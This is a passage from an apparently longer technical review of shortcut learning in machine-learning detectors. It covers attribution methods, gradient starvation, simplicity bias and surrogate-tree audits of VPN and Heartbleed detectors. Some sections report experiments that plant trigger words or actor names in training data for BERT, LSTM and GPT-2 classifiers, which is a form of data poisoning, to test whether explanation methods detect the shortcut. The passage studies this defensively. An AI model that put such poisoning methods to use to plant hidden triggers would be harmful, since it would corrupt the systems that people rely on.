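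SHAP is open to the same extrapolation errors, because it also combines one example's values with another's. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear model with interaction terms to a set of Boston house prices that averaged about $22,500. For one house valued at $8,800, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the local tax rate. The calculation used made-up houses for which the model predicted absurd prices, including one of about −$1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, which is somewhat reassuring for detectors that use random forests.

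### Do attribution methods find a planted shortcut?

Simulations can show that a measure is biased, but not whether an analyst would find a real shortcut with it. To test that, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model learned it, and apply an attribution method, which scores parts of an input (such as words or pixels) by their contribution to the prediction.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text. They used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. To each they added about 20% more examples, containing marker words that determined the label. The label depended on a single word in the simplest version, on two words occurring together in another, and on the order of two words in a third. The resulting models scored at least 99.7% on test texts whose labels depended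 only on the markers, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so there was little doubt that the first group relied on the markers.

The researchers then measured what share of the marker words each method placed at the top of its ranking. The table gives some results for short film reviews. LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT is a transformer, the type behind most current language models.

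| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's representation) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME (hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

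The best method for BERT was mediocre on the LSTM's word pairs, and the best method for the LSTM failed on BERT. Small technical choices mattered as much. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its overall size, the score for a single word fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. A method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. A team that wants to trust a ranking would do well to test the method first by planting a shortcut in its own detector.

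Real shortcuts are rarely this obvious. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. After training on these reviews, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 84% to 54% accuracy on positive reviews when the researchers inserted the actor from the negative ones. Its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they inserted the actor from the positive ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model classified reviews by the name almost every time.

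Eshuijs and colleagues compared three attribution methods by how clearly their scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME and the researchers' own new method both did better than integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The new method traces the output back through the parts of the model that carry information between words. It left the widest gap between planted and random names and needed one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When the researchers switched off the components it had identified, the accuracy lost to misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, so it had found much of the mechanism. The comparison covered only the scores of names, so it shows how well an analyst could use the methods to confirm a suspicion about names. An analyst without that suspicion would have had to notice the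 name among all the other words.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined that harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on this signal if adding it to other pictures changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

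When the researchers knew about the tag and showed a tagged picture to a model that relied on it, the attribution maps mostly highlighted the tag. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The methods did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. An analyst who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one, where no map can highlight it.

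The maps also gave false alarms, so in this test a highlighted tag was hardly evidence that the model used it. For dog photographs with a tag, the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the tag-only map, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for reliant models. With the simplest gradient method, the normal models' maps highlighted the tag slightly more than the reliant models' did.

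Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the models that relied on them a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods. The explanations made these participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned about shortcuts, only the group given TCAV rejected the models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user names in advance.

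Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 models with a planted signal and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even on pictures without the planted signal.

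This is a fair correction to the idea that the maps are uninformative, but it offers an analyst little help yet, because the classifier had learned from 140 models, each labelled by whether it used that signal. A team that could assemble such a collection would already know about the shortcut.

All these experiments used images or text. A possible shortcut is easier to notice in log data, because an analyst who might overlook a blurred background will see a field called "duration" at the top of a ranking of eight fields. Deciding what that position means is the difficult part.

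### Reading a ranking as knowledge about attacks

In *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention*, Hossan, Rubel and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used dataset of traffic from a test network on which researchers staged attacks. Each record summarises one connection in about 80 measurements and omits the message content, so every input is an auxiliary field. This ranking comes from the impurity decreases in their random forest.

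| Field | Importance |
|---|---|
| Flow duration | about 0.28 |
| Packet length | about 0.24 |
| Destination port (the number that identifies the service contacted) | about 0.18 |
| Protocol | about 0.12 |
| Packets sent forward | about 0.10 |
| Packets sent backward | about 0.08 |

Hossan and colleagues interpret the top three fields as reflecting how attacks work. Traffic floods consist of very short connections, while intruders who want lasting access may keep a connection open unusually long. Password guessing concentrates on a few ports, and attacks on websites use web ports. The researchers suggest that a detector using little more than these three fields might be nearly as good and much faster.

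Each of these explanations is plausible, but the ranking doesn't support them over the alternatives. An explanation that allows for both unusually short and unusually long connections would fit almost any ranking with duration near the top. Ordinary browsing uses the same web ports as attacks on websites, so the port number alone cannot separate the two. Impurity decrease also favours fields with many possible values, and duration has far more than protocol, which has three in these data. The team had also deleted one field from every pair with a correlation above 0.95, so a surviving field may have received credit for several others.

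The way the data were produced offers another explanation. The people who staged the attacks chose the tools, their settings and their targets. If one tool closes every connection after the same interval, duration will identify that tool very well without revealing much about attacks in general. Hossan and colleagues split the records at random, so connections from the same staged attack could be in both the training and the test data, and a detector that recognised only the tool would have scored as well as one that recognised attacks in general. They report an AUROC of 1.00, which means perfect separation, and acknowledge that such a result can come from an unusually easy data set or from leakage. They did not test the models on another data set, although they write that poor results there would suggest the models had memorised peculiarities of this one.

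That test would be a good start, though a drop in the score could also come from ordinary domain shift. A more informative test would train two detectors on these data, one with duration and one without, and run both on attacks that other people had staged with other tools. The detector with duration should still do better if duration reflects how attacks work, but it should have no advantage and may do worse if duration reflects the tools' settings. Researchers could also repeat one of the original attacks with a different time limit and see whether the detector that uses duration still raises an alarm.

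### From use to misuse

A ranking can show that a model uses a field. A forest that splits on duration uses duration, whatever the reason. For other models, the most direct check is to shuffle the field and count how many outputs change, regardless of accuracy. In the example of the flag and the length, shuffling the length changed about 18% of the classifications but left accuracy on new requests at about 82%, because it corrected roughly as many errors as it caused. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in a model's output under plain shuffling is zero only if the model does not use the field. Some of the change may come from impossible combinations of values, so the check is better at showing that a model uses a field than how much the field matters on real traffic.

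A low rank is much weaker evidence that a model does not depend on a field, as in the voting example with duration. Rankings also do not show the direction of an effect, such as whether short or long connections raise the alarm. An analyst can sometimes learn this from a surrogate tree, a small tree trained to copy the model's outputs.

No ranking can show that a detector is wrong to use a field, because all four measures depend only on the model and the data they are given. Two companies could have identical logs and identical detectors that rely on the 503 status code. At one company, the failed requests come from malware on employees' machines trying unregistered domain names, so the code is supporting evidence. At the other, analysts recorded the malware in a laboratory without internet access, where every request was bound to fail. Each measure would give the same numbers for both detectors,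 but only the second has learned a shortcut. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out how the malicious traffic was recorded or test the detectors on malware that could reach the internet.

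## Why training favours the easier signal

Decision trees and neural networks both learn in small steps, and each step makes the change that reduces the error most at that moment. The model therefore tends to learn an easy signal, such as a duration, first. After that, few errors remain from which it could learn anything about the domain name.

### Trees choose one question at a time

Decision-tree training chooses each split for its immediate gain, without checking what later splits could add. *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (2012) explains that most software still uses this greedy method because finding the best possible tree is computationally hard. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), taking the largest immediate gain should also keep the tree small, which should help it do better on new data.

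A common measure of separation is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the label. If a share p of a group is malicious, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This measure is 1 for an even mix of labels and 0 for a group with only one label. Suppose that half of 1,000 requests are malicious. Of the malicious requests, 95% have a short duration and 80% have a generated-looking name. Of the harmless requests, 95% have a long duration and 80% have a name that doesn't look generated.

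gain from the duration = 1 − H(0.95) ≈ 0.71 bits

gain from the name = 1 − H(0.80) ≈ 0.28 bits

The tree splits on the duration first. If the two features' errors are independent, splitting next on the name produces these four groups.

| Duration | Name | Malicious | Harmless | Tree's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | generated-looking | 380 | 5 | malicious |
| short | ordinary | 95 | 20 | malicious |
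| long | generated-looking | 20 | 95 | harmless |
| long | ordinary | 5 | 380 | harmless |

The name now adds only 0.06 bits, a fifth of its original value. The tree tests both features, but the duration alone determines every classification. On a network where durations had nothing to do with malware, the tree's accuracy would fall to 50%, while a tree that used only the name would still be right 80% of the time.

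Greedy splitting has more trouble with content that is informative only in combination. Suppose a name is malicious if either its first or its last letter is a vowel, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. The two letters together determine the label, but splitting on either one leaves 250 malicious and 250 harmless requests on each side, so the gain is zero. A duration that matched the label only 55% of the time would gain 0.007 bits and be chosen for the first split.

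Logicians call this pattern XOR ("exclusive or"). *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) uses the same reasoning to explain why, in its benchmark, random forests did badly on XOR data but very well on ring-shaped data, where every split on a relevant feature helps. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that the first greedy split on XOR data is effectively random, whereas a tree planned two levels ahead makes no errors.

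A deep tree can still find the right pair of letters by luck if it has few fields to choose from, but this becomes very unlikely with many irrelevant fields. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that the number of examples a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the number of fields. By its formula, a greedy tree with 100 fields and 7 million examples would still have at least half the squared error of a constant guess. A similar bound covers forests. In simulations in *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024), no choice of settings solved the problem for ordinary random forests, but modified forests that look for combinations did considerably better.

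Designers can also compute the combinations in advance. The Cisco detector, for example, counts rare and common three-character sequences, so a single split on one of these counts uses information from the whole name. How easy the content is to learn therefore depends partly on how the designers encode it.

### In networks, the first signal uses up the error

A neural network learns by gradient descent. It classifies some examples, a loss function measures the error, and training shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

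At the start of training on the same 1,000 requests, p is 0.5 for every request, so the errors add up to 500. The name indicates the correct label for 80% of the requests and the wrong one for 20%, so the net push towards using the name is (0.8 − 0.2) × 500 = 300. Suppose the network learns the duration first and becomes 95% confident in it. The 950 requests that the duration classifies correctly then have an error of 0.05 each, and the other 50 have an error of 0.95 each. The errors now add up to 95, and the push towards the name falls to 0.6 × 95 = 57. If the duration matched every label, the push would shrink towards zero as the network's confidence grew.

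*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it formally and proved that it occurs in an idealised, very wide network with two coupled features. In that setting, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

They also demonstrated it with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned the curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, just far enough for a straight line to separate them, the network learned to use only horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which red arrows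 mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows gets every example right, so it cannot learn chess from the book.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, removed much of the idealisation by analysing a small nonlinear network trained in the ordinary way. In their data, the content is an XOR of two inputs and a third input is the shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and its growing confidence then suppresses the learning of the XOR. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even with enough training data to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

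The outcome can be better if a fixed share of the examples contradicts the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs and enough such exceptions, the network eventually learned the XOR too, using different units, although it never forgot the shortcut. They have a full proof only for the case of very rare exceptions. For a single simplified unit, they calculated that the content signal grows at the rate

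R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where λ is the share of exceptions. R is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. By this estimate, learning the content takes roughly three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%, and 20 times as long with 0.1%.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mechanism. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the exceptions dominate the remaining updates. In a sufficiently capable network, this can overcome the bias towards the simple signal. In the calculation above, the 50 exceptions are 5% of the requests but produce half of the remaining error. Starvation therefore seems to delay learning from the content more often than it prevents it. But malware recorded without internet access supplies no exceptions, because none of its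 requests contradicts the status code.

### Simple signals can beat more accurate ones

Gradient starvation explains how the first signal learned crowds out the others, but which signal comes first depends on more than accuracy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ranked features by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. Their simplest feature needs one cut, with one class above zero and the other below. A five-band feature needs four, because the classes alternate from band to band. Name length would be a five-band feature if generated names had 8–9 or 14–15 letters and harmless names had any other length.

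Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on a data set in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. Each example had one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, five-band features. After training, randomising the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising the other 49 left their classifications unchanged and had no visible effect on their confidence. A version with 249 complex features gave the same result. The networks could learn the complex features, since they scored 100% when the researchers removed the simple one.

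The team found the same extreme preference in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, a zero for every car and a one for every truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone.

In the next experiment, the researchers weakened the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band features still predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the simple feature was randomised. Without that feature, the same networks reached 100%, so adding it had lowered their accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training data. The networks were small and the data artificial, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often.

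In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain such cases by separating a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden values, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. To measure bias, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data.

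When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. With 64-fold amplification, they relied too much on a shortcut that was only 85% predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models. Hermann and colleagues saw a similar pattern with photographs of birds. A standard image network used the background more than its predictivity justified. Removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy when bird and background pointed to different labels.

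In log data, differences in scale can amplify some features relative to others. Byte counts can run into the millions, while the share of vowels in a name lies between 0 and 1, so the byte counts will probably be more available to a network that receives the raw values. Putting all features on the same scale should remove this advantage. Decision trees do not have this problem, because changing a feature's units changes the threshold but not how the data is split.

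Training can also end up favouring a shortcut because its values are large. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the max-margin solution, which separates all the training examples by a set distance using the smallest possible weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on data with an amplified shortcut and a stable feature that predicted every label. The models used the shortcut for most examples, memorised the exceptions, and did worse than guessing when the shortcut's relationship to the label reversed. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that a max-margin classifier must use the shortcut if fitting the exceptions alone takes much smaller weights than fitting all the data by content.

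### What later work revised

Hermann and colleagues concluded from a mathematical analysis that the bias is inevitable in a simple nonlinear network. Their proof relies on an approximation of the network, and the effect first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) confirms that shortcut learning is a side effect of simplicity bias but finds that the bias is "not an inevitable effect" of gradient descent. Its experiments used images made of two tiles and varied the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The standard function led to shortcut learning, while specially learned functions could steer the network towards either tile but did not eliminate shortcuts completely.

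Linear models are less safe than Hermann and colleagues' results suggest. In a toy model with a perfectly predictive core feature, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that a linear model favours the shortcut when

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. At 95%, the shortcut needs to be only 11% stronger than the core feature, and at 80% it needs to be 67% stronger.

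Predictivity and availability may also be harder to separate than the original experiments implied. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the label. Researchers also still disagree on what "simple" means. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several definitions, including ones based on a feature's size and position in an image, a network's internal structure, and the speed of learning.

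Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a definition that also accounts for the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per label

A more complex rule shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the added complexity. Suppose a duration rule needs 0.29 extra bits per label, as in the example with 95% accuracy, and a content rule makes no errors but takes 2,000 more bits to describe. The duration rule gives the shorter total description up to about 7,000 examples, after which the content rule does.

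More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues predict that a network with enough examples will start to use complex cues that reveal which environment an example came from, because these improve its predictions on the training data. In experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, networks changed the features they used in the predicted order. For a detector of malicious requests, such a cue might be a combination of header values that identifies one company's proxy. Collecting millions more requests from the same few companies could therefore lead the detector to switch from a crude shortcut to a subtler one.

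### Equal scores, different reliance

If several rules fit the data equally well, chance can decide which one a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with nearly the same test score. Those models may behave very differently on other data. They looked for such differences by training the same kind of model repeatedly and changing only small details, such as the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices.

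Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

Another experiment involved auxiliary fields in hospital records. Its model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and the data covered 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood that hospitals usually measure in a routine morning panel. Patients who need closer monitoring often have additional tests at other times. The timing and choice of tests therefore reflect the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition, and another hospital may organise its tests differently.

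D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure based on precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the patients' records to other times of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores dropped and varied more. These changes affected one model far more than another that differed only in its seed, and the decisions that changed in each were mostly for different patients or times. A model trained without the timestamp did equally well on the ordinary test, so relying on the time of day was not necessary to score well on it.

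The seed probably matters most when competing signals are about equally easy to learn, because if one is much easier, nearly every network will learn it. This would reconcile these results with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks consistently chose the same feature. Even an ensemble of their independently trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. In that case, retraining with a new seed, which the Cisco team suggested as a response to evasion, may change little.

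### Is the learner at fault, or the data?

The main objection is that a model may be right to rely on an auxiliary field. If the duration matches the label for 95% of requests and the name for 80%, the best classifier for those data follows the duration whenever the two disagree, as the tree in the first example did. The fault would then lie with the people who collected the data or set the goal. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, so even a perfect learner would have used the ink.

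This objection applies to one of Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images in which the digit's colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. In the test images, colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and standard training scored 23.7%. A penalty on large outputs, which they designed to counter starvation, raised this to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, and the best classifier for the training data would have followed the colour. The penalty traded accuracy on the training images, which fell from 91% to 70%, for accuracy on the test images. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test images to choose the penalty's strength.

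Tree-based models provide a similar case. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* reports experiments on using measured features of a problem to choose a method for solving it. With all features, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, explained 83% of the variation in the outcome on ordinary test problems but only 17% after the researchers transformed the problems. A version restricted to features that do not change under the transformation explained 41%. The other features helped predict the outcome in the original data, so it was reasonable for the model to use them there.

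An experiment can show that the learner is at fault only if the model could have learned a better rule from the same data.

| Experiment | Easier signal alone | Content alone | Best rule for the training data | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with duration and name (invented) | 95% | 80% | duration | duration |
| Coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues | 80% or 90% | 75% | colour | mostly colour |
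| One cut or five bands, Shah and colleagues | 100% | 100% | either | one-cut feature only |
| One cut or seven bands, Shah and colleagues | 95% | 100% | bands | one-cut feature only |
| 64-fold amplification, Hermann and colleagues | 85% | 90% | mostly content | amplified feature, too much |

The seven-band and amplification experiments answer the objection because, in both, a classifier that relied more on content would have scored higher even on data like its training data. Puli and colleagues' models also relied on a less accurate feature when a perfectly predictive one was available. Training can therefore favour an easier signal over a more accurate one, but a detector's heavy use of an auxiliary field does not by itself show that this has happened.

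Developers can delete the field, retrain the detector and test it on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues' networks improved from 95% to 100% without the easier signal, which suggests that the learner was at fault. The tree in the first example would drop from 95% to 80%, because the duration carried information that the name did not. Such a drop would not show that the field is sound, because the field could still be an artefact of data collection.

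## Copying a model with a small tree, then tampering with its inputs

Unlike an importance ranking, a surrogate tree can suggest how a field leads to an alarm, because it copies the detector's outputs with rules that people can read. An analyst then changes the inputs used in those rules and checks whether the detector's outputs change too.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool for this purpose, Trustee, and tried it on published detectors with public code and data. In the four cases they describe in detail, the trees led them to real weaknesses. Tampering with the inputs was just as important, because in at least two cases the detector did not depend on them as the tree suggested.

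### How Trustee builds its tree

Trustee needs only the detector's outputs and a set of inputs, normally the training data. With the suggested settings, it works as follows.

1. Run the detector on all the inputs and replace the original labels with the detector's outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of these examples. Fit a decision tree to one part of them and test it on the rest.
3. Find the test examples on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the pool again so that later trees are more likely to learn from them.
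4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that matches the detector best.
5. Prune that tree to its ten largest branches, measured by the number of examples in each.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and output the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

The match between tree and detector is the tree's fidelity. For a classifier, Trustee computes it as an F1 score, with the detector's outputs in place of the true labels. For a detector that produces a numerical score, it uses R²:

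R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between tree and detector) / (variance of the detector's scores)

An R² of 1 means the tree matches the detector's scores perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the detector's average score, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

Step 6 is meant to keep the tree stable from run to run. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others only about 80% of the time.

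An expert then examines the tree and the values of its fields. If a few fields can reproduce most of the detector's decisions, it may have learned a shortcut, or the task may simply be easy. Another warning sign is a detector that does equally well after researchers delete its top field and retrain it, because other fields must then carry the same signal. The expert can also compare the range of values in the data with the range real networks produce. Jacobs and colleagues treat all of these as leads to check with altered or newly collected data.

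### Three bytes that reproduce every decision

The first case is a neural network that separates ordinary traffic from VPN (virtual private network) traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel. The model took the first 784 bytes of each recorded session as input, with each byte as a feature. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

Trustee produced a tree with only three splits, each on a single byte, that matched the network on every test example. Jacobs and colleagues then checked those bytes and found that all the ordinary traffic had been saved with Ethernet headers, which hold the hardware addresses of the two machines, but about 90% of the VPN traffic had none. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore had a different meaning in each class.

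| Byte (counting from 0) | Most VPN recordings | Ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | length of the packet | receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | position of a fragment in a split packet | sender's hardware address |
| 49 | protocol number | sender's hardware address |

The first split tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, which has nothing to do with tunnels. In the VPN packets, this byte is the protocol number, which was always 6 or 17, so they pass. In the ordinary traffic, it is part of a hardware address and happened to be above 17 for all but two machines.

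*Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints* (2026) points to a wider problem with this dataset. The VPN and ordinary traffic were recorded in separate sessions, so the two classes can also differ in timing, software versions and network conditions. The study removes those differences by using newer recordings of the same connections before and after they enter the tunnel.

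If the tree described what the network depended on, changing the three bytes should have fooled the network. Jacobs and colleagues changed those bytes in the VPN examples to imitate ordinary traffic, so that the tree's rules would misclassify every example. They then altered whole ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
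| 32–63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0–63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0–127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no measurable effect because the network had plenty of other shortcuts. An Ethernet header takes up 14 bytes, so its absence shifts everything after it. Byte 23 is an even simpler clue. It belongs to a field where the recording software stores the connection type, and in the paper's two example inputs it is 1 for the ordinary connection and 101 for the VPN. The researchers did not test this byte separately.

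The results for the larger ranges are harder to interpret. Random bytes create packets that no machine would send, the same extrapolation problem that affects permutation importance. The first 128 bytes can also include the start of the encrypted data, so some of the drop to 0.398 may come from lost content. Still, the network performed poorly even though 656 of the 784 bytes were intact.

### Matching outputs without matching causes

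A surrogate tree can match a detector on every record without showing which fields the detector depends on. Suppose a detector takes a majority vote of three yes/no fields that always agree in the recorded data. A tree that splits on only one of them, whichever it is, will match the detector on every record. If the tree uses the first field and an analyst then reverses that field in every record, all the tree's outputs change but the detector's stay the same, because the other two fields outvote the first. The tree's fidelity falls from 100% to zero.

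Fidelity is therefore always relative to a set of inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this explicit for a model f that outputs probabilities and a surrogate g:

disagreement = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x from a chosen distribution

Trustee normally uses the training data, where the competing shortcuts occur together and are therefore hardest to tell apart.

A tree can also reach high fidelity easily when the detector is nearly always right, because a tree trained on the true labels could match the detector closely without any access to it. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between selecting trees for fidelity and selecting them for accuracy, which they attributed to the detectors' excellent accuracy. A faithful tree may therefore describe one easy way to separate the classes in the dataset, which is not necessarily the way the detector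 separates them.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap between language models. The researchers gave 11 models yes/no questions about short texts, then compared the models' outputs and how much those outputs changed when individual sentences were deleted. The median r² between pairs of models was 0.718 for the outputs but only 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. The gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, so much of the original agreement was agreement on the answer. The figures do not carry over to Trustee, because these models were not trained to copy each other, but the same caution applies, since a tree can match a model's outputs and still respond differently when the inputs change.

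A surrogate can also omit the part of a model that makes it useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network's outputs closely, with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. Likewise, a small tree might reveal a detector's shortcut but leave out a content rule the detector also uses.

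An analyst can change only the fields in the tree to test whether the detector needs them, or keep those fields and scramble all the others to test whether they are enough on their own. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a version of the second test to the internal parts of the models it studies. A simple rule passes only if it still matches the model after an intervention that preserves just the parts named in the rule. Jacobs and colleagues ran only the first test on the VPN network.

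A detector can depend heavily on a field that it could largely have done without, so a large effect from tampering does not show that the field was necessary. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) used the same VPN dataset to train a network that recognises which application produced a packet. The network was right 93.62% of the time with internet addresses hidden. When they also hid the port numbers and the counters that keep packets in order, its accuracy fell to 50.21%. A network retrained without any of these fields reached 91.12%.

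### Heartbleed: response size and timing

Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software used by web servers. A client can keep a connection alive by sending a short "heartbeat" message along with the message's length. An attacker sends a length much larger than the real one. A vulnerable server returns that many bytes, making up the difference with whatever comes next in its memory, which may include passwords.

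Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of staged attacks with known errors. Each record describes one connection using 78 measurements. Heartbleed attacks were so rare that the quarter of the data used for testing had only three examples, which suggests the training data had about nine. They duplicated examples from the rare classes until all the classes were the same size. The forest then correctly identified all three Heartbleed test examples.

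Trustee's full tree for this forest had 899 nodes, but its three largest branches were easy to read. The first split separated Heartbleed from everything else by the size of the largest packet the server sent, with a threshold of about 12,000 bytes. When the researchers removed this field, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well, because the attacker's connections in the recordings had stayed open between heartbeats.

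Response size has a real link to the attack, which makes the server return more data than it should. An attacker who wants to read a lot of the server's memory has to cause large responses or send many requests, so response size is supporting evidence, though a patient attacker could request smaller pieces. A mismatch between the stated and actual lengths of the heartbeat message would be a more direct sign, but the 78 measurements do not include it.

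The timing has no such link. The stolen data arrive with the server's response, so an attacker can close the connection immediately afterwards without losing any of them. The long times in the dataset came from how someone happened to run the attack.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the forest on 1,000 new attacks they staged themselves, and it missed all of them. They used the same tool and packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data.

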